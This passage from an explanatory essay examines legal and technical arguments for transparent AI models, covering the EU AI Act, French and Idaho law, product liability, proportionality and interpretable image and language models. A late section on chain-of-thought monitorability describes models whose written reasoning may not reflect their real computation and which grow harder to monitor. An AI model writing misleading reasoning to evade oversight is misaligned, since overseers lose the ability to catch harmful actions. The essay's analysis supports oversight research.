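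The right may still be of little use for now. The rules for classifying credit models and similar systems as high-risk start on December 2, 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover. The Act applies to a high-risk system already in use by that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduced an opaque model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

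Article 13 comes closer to requiring a transparent model. Suppliers of high-risk systems must make them "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under the amended timetable, these requirements start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

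A supplier can probably comply by providing a good explanation tool with an opaque model, because the organisation using the model only has to be able to interpret its output, which is less demanding than following the calculation. Article 14, on human oversight, supports this reading because it mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available" to the people overseeing the system. Article 13 also protects the lender rather than the applicant, so a supplier that gave the lender a thorough manual could comply even if the applicant learned nothing.

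### Automated decisions by French public bodies

France has a stricter rule, though only for public bodies. In 2018 its parliament allowed them to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. More than 100 senators objected that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, officials would not know which rules they were applying. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), but interpreted it in a way that limits opaque algorithms.

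The public body must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they ask, describe its main features. If it can't describe them without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. A person can appeal to the public body, which must then reconsider without relying only on the algorithm. Algorithms that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, can't be the sole basis for a decision.

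The official responsible must also control the algorithm well enough to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it handled the person's case. The Conseil concluded that a public body can't rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the official's control and approval.

This does not rule out every machine-learning model. An agency could train a neural network once, approve it and leave it unchanged, so the network would not be revising its own rules. The requirement for a detailed explanation is the greater obstacle. The sponsors of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed almost the same wording and said it would prevent decisions by algorithms that officials can no longer explain, such as deep learning. A short list of the main factors would probably not be detailed enough, so an agency with an opaque model would need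 an unusually complete and accurate post-hoc explanation.

An agency can avoid the rule by having an official take part in the decision. A French report published by Vie-publique.fr, a government information site, describes continuing doubts about how much people contribute to these "partially automated" decisions and about the explanations the public receives. It mentions complaints about Affelnet, the system that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools. If an official approves hundreds of results an hour, the agency may avoid the stricter rule without giving anyone more consideration.

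### Pretrial risk tools in Idaho

Idaho was the first US state to pass a law specifically promoting transparency in pretrial risk assessment, according to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Courts use pretrial risk assessment tools to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The law took effect in July 2019 and remains in the Idaho Code as *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019).

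The law requires the records used to build and validate a tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. A defendant can review all the calculations and data behind his score, and neither the tool's builder nor its user can block this by claiming a trade secret. An earlier version of the bill, the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019), would also have banned any tool until it was shown to be free of bias against protected groups, but legislators dropped that requirement.

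The law is very effective against secrecy but does little to make complex models understandable. The builder of a neural network could publish its code, training data and millions of parameters, and a defendant could review every calculation and still not understand his score. The law requires tools to be "transparent", and its detailed provisions all concern disclosure, though a court might read the word more broadly. The law does not require a post-hoc explanation, and one could not replace the required disclosures.

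In practice, Idaho courts now use simple tools to assess pretrial risk. Since January 1, 2025, the Idaho Supreme Court's order *In Re* (2024) has allowed them to consider only tools it has approved, which are the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment. Both add up points for a small number of facts. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine, including the defendant's age and past failures to appear in court. The tools must be validated on local cases by 2030 and every five years after that. But the Supreme Court chose them for their record of validation, and its order does not mention whether people can understand them.

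### A right to a glass box

Garrett and Rudin argue that defendants in criminal cases need more than disclosure and should have a right to "glass box" AI, meaning models that the judge, jurors and lawyers can fully understand. The right would cover risk scores and software that analyses mixed DNA samples, recognises faces or predicts where crimes will occur. The government would have to justify any exception with strong evidence.

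Their argument starts from a trade-off that courts have often accepted. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered his COMPAS score at sentencing even though the company kept the formula secret. He could check the answers and public records that went into the score, as the state's supreme court noted, but not how the formula weighed them. The court allowed judges to use such scores if they received warnings about the tool's limits and did not treat the score as decisive.

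Garrett and Rudin reply that courts have assumed secrecy and complexity make predictions more accurate. If a readable model predicts re-arrest equally well, the government loses nothing by using it, and the defendant can challenge the calculation. They add that criminal records contain many errors, which a lawyer is more likely to find if she can see how each entry affects the score.

In the experiments on apartment prices, people who could read a model did not reliably notice its mistakes, which is a reason for caution. A defence lawyer is better placed to find mistakes than those participants were, because she is looking for them, has time to examine one case, and can hire an expert. The proposal could therefore help defendants even if judges made no better use of a readable score than of an opaque one.

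An opaque model with post-hoc explanations would not satisfy Garrett and Rudin, because the lawyer would be questioning an approximation of the model that produced the score. But no US court appears to have recognised the right they propose. Legislators could create it by amending Idaho's law to require that a trained person be able to follow the calculation.

### Safer designs in product liability

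Suppose a company sells a power saw without a blade guard, and a $20 guard would have prevented most injuries without making the saw less useful. Someone who loses a finger could argue that the design was defective. Many US courts follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law. Under it, she would have to show that a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risk, that the saw was not reasonably safe without it, and that the defect caused her injury.

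The test resembles the search for less discriminatory alternatives, but it protects anyone a product might physically harm. It also resembles the case for the scorecard, because a company that could have made a safer product at little cost has a weak excuse for not doing so. Some states do not require proof of an alternative. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than consumers would expect, and in California the manufacturer may have to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks.

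#### Whether software is a product

US courts disagree about whether software is a product under liability law. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment after a man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a product under New Jersey's product liability law because it was neither a physical object nor similar to one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

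The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume either point once the claimant shows that it is likely. Opacity could therefore make it easier for an injured person to win, although the directive does not treat opacity itself as a defect.

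The refused loan applicant would gain little from either body of law. Product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, whereas her loss is financial, and nobody sold a product if the lender built the model itself.

#### Whether the opacity caused the injury

A patient with a physical injury has a better case. Suppose a hospital buys an opaque model that wrongly sends home 300 of 10,000 pneumonia patients. An equally accurate readable model would have made the same errors, but doctors would have caught 40 of them, which makes the readable model the safer design.

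A patient sent home because of the opaque model still has to show that its opacity caused her injury. A US court normally requires her to prove that a transparent model would more likely than not have helped her. Doctors would have prevented only 40 of the 300 errors, or 13 per cent, so she needs evidence about her own case.

She might have it if the model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia, as did models trained on the records that Caruana and colleagues studied. If she has asthma, her expert could show that doctors reading the model would have seen the mistake and removed it, and that she would have stayed in hospital if the corrected model had been used.

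However, the court might not need to decide whether opacity is a defect. The hospital's vendor could have used a readable model to find the problem in the records, then sold a corrected opaque model. That would also have been a safer design, so the patient could win because of what the original model had learned about asthma. Product liability gives vendors a good reason to find and fix dangerous patterns, but they can still sell opaque models after doing so.

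### The necessity step in European law

European courts use a test called proportionality to review measures that restrict people's rights. It usually has four steps:

1. The measure has a legitimate aim, such as preventing benefit fraud.
2. It helps to achieve that aim.
3. It is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work equally well.
4. Its benefits justify the restriction on people's rights.

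The third step closely matches the argument for transparent models. If an agency could detect fraud equally well with a readable model, and an opaque one makes it harder for people to defend themselves, the opaque model is not necessary.

The third step is less effective if the readable model is slightly less accurate. Suppose an agency's opaque model scored 73.0 per cent and its readable one 72.8 per cent, as the lender's did in its first test. The agency could argue that the readable model does not work *equally* well, and so pass the third step. A court would then have to decide at the fourth step whether 20 extra correct predictions in 10,000 justify leaving people unable to check decisions about them. The fourth step therefore serves partly as a tolerance, but a judge sets it case by case, usually after the agency has deployed its model.

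In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a system that combined Dutch government records to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model. The court held that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between preventing fraud and respecting private life, partly because people could not verify how the system worked.

The Court of Justice went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerned software that screens airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. EU law required authorities to set the screening criteria in advance. Like the French court, the Court of Justice held that this requirement rules out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human review. It also warned that an opaque system might prevent passengers from finding out why they were flagged, and so deprive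 them of an effective remedy in court. An after-the-fact explanation might meet that concern if it were accurate enough for a judge to test.

Neither court compared an opaque model with an equally accurate readable one. A claimant who presented such a readable model would have a stronger argument at the third step than these claimants had.

Proportionality mainly binds public bodies, but the GDPR applies a similar idea to companies. Under its principle of data minimisation, a company may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. If a scorecard with 10 facts predicts loan default as well as a model with 400, a European regulator could ask why the lender needs the other 390. The lender could answer by building an opaque model that uses the same 10 facts, because the principle doesn't restrict how a company combines the data it needs.

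## Images and language models, where a transparent equal is rare

A scorecard can match the lender's opaque model partly because each entry in a credit record already means something to a person. Photographs and letters aren't divided into entries like these. A hospital will rarely find a fully transparent model that reads chest X-rays as well as a neural network does. When it can't find one, premise 1 fails and the argument for a duty to use a transparent model doesn't apply. But some image and language models are easier to follow than others, and organisations use these models for some jobs that don't require them.

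### Comparing parts of a picture with stored examples

To make an image model readable, Rudin starts from the way experts explain a picture to each other, by pointing to parts of it and saying why they matter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a neural network called ProtoPNet that works in a similar way. It stores small patches of its training pictures as examples, or *prototypes*, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, describe the calculation, which for a new picture has four steps:

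1. A neural network turns the picture into a grid of numbers that summarise its parts.
2. The program measures the distance between each prototype and the parts of the grid. A short distance counts as a high similarity.
3. It multiplies each prototype's similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each species.
4. It converts the totals into probabilities.

Suppose there are only two species, each with a head and a throat prototype, and every weight is 1. A picture scores 4 and 3 on the clay-coloured sparrow's prototypes, and 1 and 2 on the other bird's. The totals are 7 and 3, and the last step converts them to a probability of about 98 per cent that the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow.

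The prototypes and scores are part of the calculation, so producing them doesn't require a second model. The usual post-hoc explanation for a picture is a saliency map, which highlights the areas that affected the output but doesn't show how the network used them. In Rudin's example, the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same dog photograph look almost the same.

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of the same kind of network without prototypes, and that several ProtoPNets combined are on a par with some of the best deep networks. "Comparable" is looser than the lender's half-point tolerance, so a hospital would have to run its own non-inferiority test. Combining networks also means there are more prototypes to read.

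Prototypes could still help the hospital find a dangerous flaw. Rudin cites a study in which Zech and colleagues found that a neural network was picking up the word "portable" on X-rays, which describes the equipment, not the patient. If a prototype network had learned the same shortcut, one of its prototypes might be the corner of the film where the word appears, and a radiologist could spot it at once. But prototypes are not the only way to find such flaws, since Zech and colleagues found this one in an ordinary network.

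### Whether people understand the parts

A prototype can be hard to interpret even when users can see it. If a picture of a bird matches a stored patch of blue feathers, the match could be due to the colour, texture or shape. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several patches for each prototype, so that a user can see, for example, that they all share a shade of blue, and reports accuracy comparable to that of earlier prototype networks. Nauta and colleagues use a separate method to explain the prototypes, which adds a post-hoc explanation to a model that was meant to work without one.

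Nobody can follow the first step of a prototype network's calculation, in which it turns a picture into the numbers it compares. The network is readable only near the end of the calculation, so it is less transparent than a scorecard, which is readable throughout.

*Concept bottleneck models* have a similar structure but use named features instead of patches. A neural network first identifies features of a bird, such as a striped chest, and a simple formula then predicts the species from them. If the network misses the stripes, a user can correct that feature and get a new prediction.

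In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using features such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 participants tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table shows how often participants were right.

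| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and six concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts did not make people significantly more accurate overall than seeing only the prediction in either study, but it did help in some circumstances. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw only the prediction. In the sparrow study, people who changed at least one concept were right 86 per cent of the time, significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

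Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are more likely to help when the task is hard, the concepts are clear and people use them actively. A hospital could choose clear concepts, such as "fluid at the base of the left lung", which radiologists can check against the X-ray.

A concept can also mean something different from its label. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), several studies have found that concept bottleneck models can pass extra information around their concepts, so their predictions are accurate but their explanations are false. The risk is greater if developers don't train the two stages independently. The paper instead proposes having one model describe the picture in ordinary words and a separate model classify it from the description alone. A person can check the description, but not how the first model arrived at it.

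### Language models that score applicants

A lender could paste an applicant's details into a large language model (a neural network trained on a huge amount of text) and ask whether she will repay. Whether the original argument applies depends on the input the lender provides and the output the lender wants.

If the lender supplies the same table of facts that its scorecard uses, the task doesn't require a language model. Rudin and colleagues found no advantage for complex models on the FICO credit data, and a language model has to predict the same noisy outcomes. It might do better for a new lender with few past loans, because it can draw on general knowledge from its training. The lender can find out by testing both on the same past applicants, as it did with its first opaque model. It should also check whether rewording the same facts changes the language model's answer, which can't happen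 with a scorecard.

The case is harder when applicants send letters, for example to explain missed payments. A scorecard can't read a letter, but the lender can divide the work. A language model could answer three questions about each letter, such as whether the missed payments all fell within one illness, and the scorecard could give points for the answers. Suppose the lender tries three approaches on 10,000 past applicants:

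| Approach | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Scorecard that ignores the letters | 72.3% |
| Language model answers three questions, scorecard decides | 73.4% |
| Language model reads everything and decides | 73.7% |

The lender has a good reason to use a language model to read the letters, since they contain useful information, but a much weaker reason to use it for the decision, since that adds only 0.3 points. If a larger test confirms that the gap is within the tolerance, the original argument for a transparent model applies to the scoring step.

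This arrangement lets each applicant check the language model's three answers against her own letter. If the model gets 2 per cent of answers wrong, and its errors are independent, about 6 per cent of applicants will have at least one wrong answer. The questions have to be clear, because the answer to a vague one such as "Does she seem responsible?" would add another opaque score to the scorecard. An employer can similarly use a language model to find licences and years of experience in job applications, then rank the candidates with a published form.

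Other tasks are open-ended, such as summarising a long medical file, writing software or answering a customer's questions. A ten-line scorecard can't do these tasks because they have no short list of possible answers to choose from, so the original argument creates no duty to use one. But open-ended tasks often accompany decisions with only a few possible outcomes. A lender can use a language model to talk to applicants and still use its scorecard to decide whom to refuse.

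A language model can also help the lender write a transparent model. The coding agents in *Agentic-imodels* already design new kinds of readable model, and a lender could ask such an agent for a scorecard. The lender can read the finished scorecard and test it on new applicants, so it doesn't matter that nobody can follow how the agent wrote it. If agents make this easy, fewer organisations will be able to say that they lack the staff to look for a transparent model.

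### Language models built to be easier to read

If a task needs a language model, an organisation might prefer one that people can partly understand. Developers have tried at least two ways of building such a model.

#### Removing most of the connections

A language model is a network of simple units, and numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. In an ordinary model nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each unit affects many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights had to be zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

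They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether text that opened with a double quotation mark should close with a single or a double one. For each choice, they removed every unit the model did not need. The remaining *circuits* were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers which kind it is. A later part of the model uses the first unit to find the mark and copies its kind from the second.

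Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unseen failure is much better evidence of understanding than giving a plausible explanation of a past output. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can also be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

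Sparse models are too impractical for any lender to have a duty to use them. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Matching a model that cost $1 million to train would therefore cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the ability of the leading models. They also spent about a day of a researcher's time explaining each circuit by hand, for tasks such as choosing a quotation mark, which is far simpler than judging a loan application.

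#### Building in named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that needs fewer resources. Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, applies a concept bottleneck to text. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Just before the model chooses each token, its calculation passes through a layer of concepts, and the score for every possible token is the sum of the concepts' contributions. A user can see which concepts raised a score, and can strengthen or suppress one to change the output.

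The table compares Steerling-8B with other open models of about the same size, before any of them was trained to follow instructions. The average covers seven tests, including the two shown.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| **Steerling-8B** | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
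| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B is nearly 16 points behind the best of these models. But the others used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training, so the concepts may account for only a small part of the gap. When Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, the layer caused a small loss that did not grow as they increased computing a thousandfold.

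What counts as an equal therefore depends on who is choosing. A developer with a fixed budget can compare the two designs at that same budget, where the transparent one seems to perform only slightly worse. A lender has to choose among finished models, and the more readable one is clearly weaker on general tests. It may still answer three questions about a letter just as well, but these tests don't measure that.

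Steerling-8B is also much less readable than a scorecard. Each score draws on up to 32 concepts from the labelled library and up to 128 that the model learned without human labels. Part of the score can come from outside these concepts. As with prototype networks, nobody can follow how the earlier layers arrive at the concepts.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is the easiest part of a model's work to read, but it isn't the model's calculation. Madsen and colleagues point out that it may give a plausible reason unrelated to how the model produced its answer. For a lender, such a reason would be no better than a false post-hoc explanation.

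A language model can use its written steps as working notes, much as a person does in long division. If it can't solve a problem without the notes, they probably contain some of the steps that led to the answer. They are weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer when it could have solved the problem without them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Both abilities make the written reasoning a less reliable guide. The study found that models that are better at predicting text, and models with certain design changes, can do more without written reasoning. Some later stages of training can increase control over the text. The researchers call the two measures imperfect, but conclude that models will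 become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar view from its own tests of leading models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

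#### Choosing between two equally capable models

Suppose a lender is choosing between two language models that read applicants' letters equally well and cost the same, but model A's written reasoning reflects its calculation better than model B's. Neither model is transparent, so the original argument doesn't apply. A weaker version does apply if "more legible" replaces "transparent" in the first premise. Model B's extra opacity makes its mistakes harder to find and has no benefit, so the lender should prefer A.

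The lender would need a way to tell which model is A. It could change one fact in each of 1,000 letters and find the cases where the recommendation changes. Suppose there are 200 such cases for each model. If A's reasoning mentions the changed fact in 180 of them and B's in 120, A's reasoning is the better guide to its recommendations. The test covers only the facts the lender thought to change, and mentioning a fact doesn't prove that the model used it as the reasoning describes.

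This preference is fairly weak for three reasons. First, written reasoning is only one kind of evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence, and B might be easier to check in some other way. Second, the benefit depends on somebody reading the text, and an applicant gets nothing from reasoning the lender never shows her. Third, readers may trust a fluent account too much. People in the apartment experiments overlooked serious errors even when they could see the true formula.

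The preference is stronger for a system that acts by itself, with access to other computers or to money. People read such a system's reasoning to catch a harmful action before it happens, and everyone the action might harm has an interest in their catching it. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that gains in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. This is much stronger than a tie-breaking rule, since it could require a developer to give up a more capable model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend more modestly that developers consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of written reasoning. An organisation could accept this even if it thinks that capability should usually take priority.

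### What the organisation still owes

Using an opaque model may be justified when it is more accurate than any transparent one, but it still burdens the people the model is used to judge. A doctor who prescribes the only effective drug still has to watch for its side effects. Similarly, an organisation with good reason to use an opaque model has three duties to reduce the burden on those people where this takes little effort.

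The organisation should publish how the most accurate readable alternative performed on the same cases, as Rudin's weaker proposal requires. For language models, the alternatives should include a divided system like the lender's, because a plain scorecard that can't read letters would overstate the accuracy gap. In the example, the lender should report the 0.3-point gap for the divided system rather than the 1.4-point gap for the scorecard.

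Developers can report on legibility too. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls on all leading AI companies to publish how long a task their models can complete without written reasoning, and how that length changes as the models get better at predicting text. OpenAI has already done so. These figures would help a buyer judge how far to rely on a model's written reasoning, though they wouldn't show whether the model's account of a particular decision is true.

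An opaque model does less harm when its use is limited to tasks where someone can check its output independently. Suppose 200 of a hospital's X-rays show a disease and the software misses 20 of them. If the hospital uses the software only to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, those 20 patients wait longer. If the software clears X-rays that nobody else will read, they go home untreated. The first use needs much less justification, even though the model and its accuracy are the same.

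A lender can limit an opaque model by using it only to approve people whom the scorecard refuses. Every applicant then has at least one way to get a loan that she can understand and plan for. The lender can't use the model to refuse borrowers whom the scorecard wrongly approves, so it should work out how much it would lose on those loans. In the kidney study, the opaque model instead handled only the cases that the readable system couldn't settle, which reduced accuracy somewhat.

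An organisation that finds no equally accurate transparent model should keep looking, because its search covered only the methods it tried, and methods for images and text are changing quickly. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models could be both more capable and easier to interpret, and Madsen and colleagues found that their concepts matched human ideas better as they used more computing.

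The organisation can repeat the comparison whenever it replaces or retrains its model, since it has to prepare test data then anyway. It doesn't need to keep searching in between. A small hospital that buys its software can't build its own prototype networks, but it can ask the vendor for a new comparison before renewing the contract.
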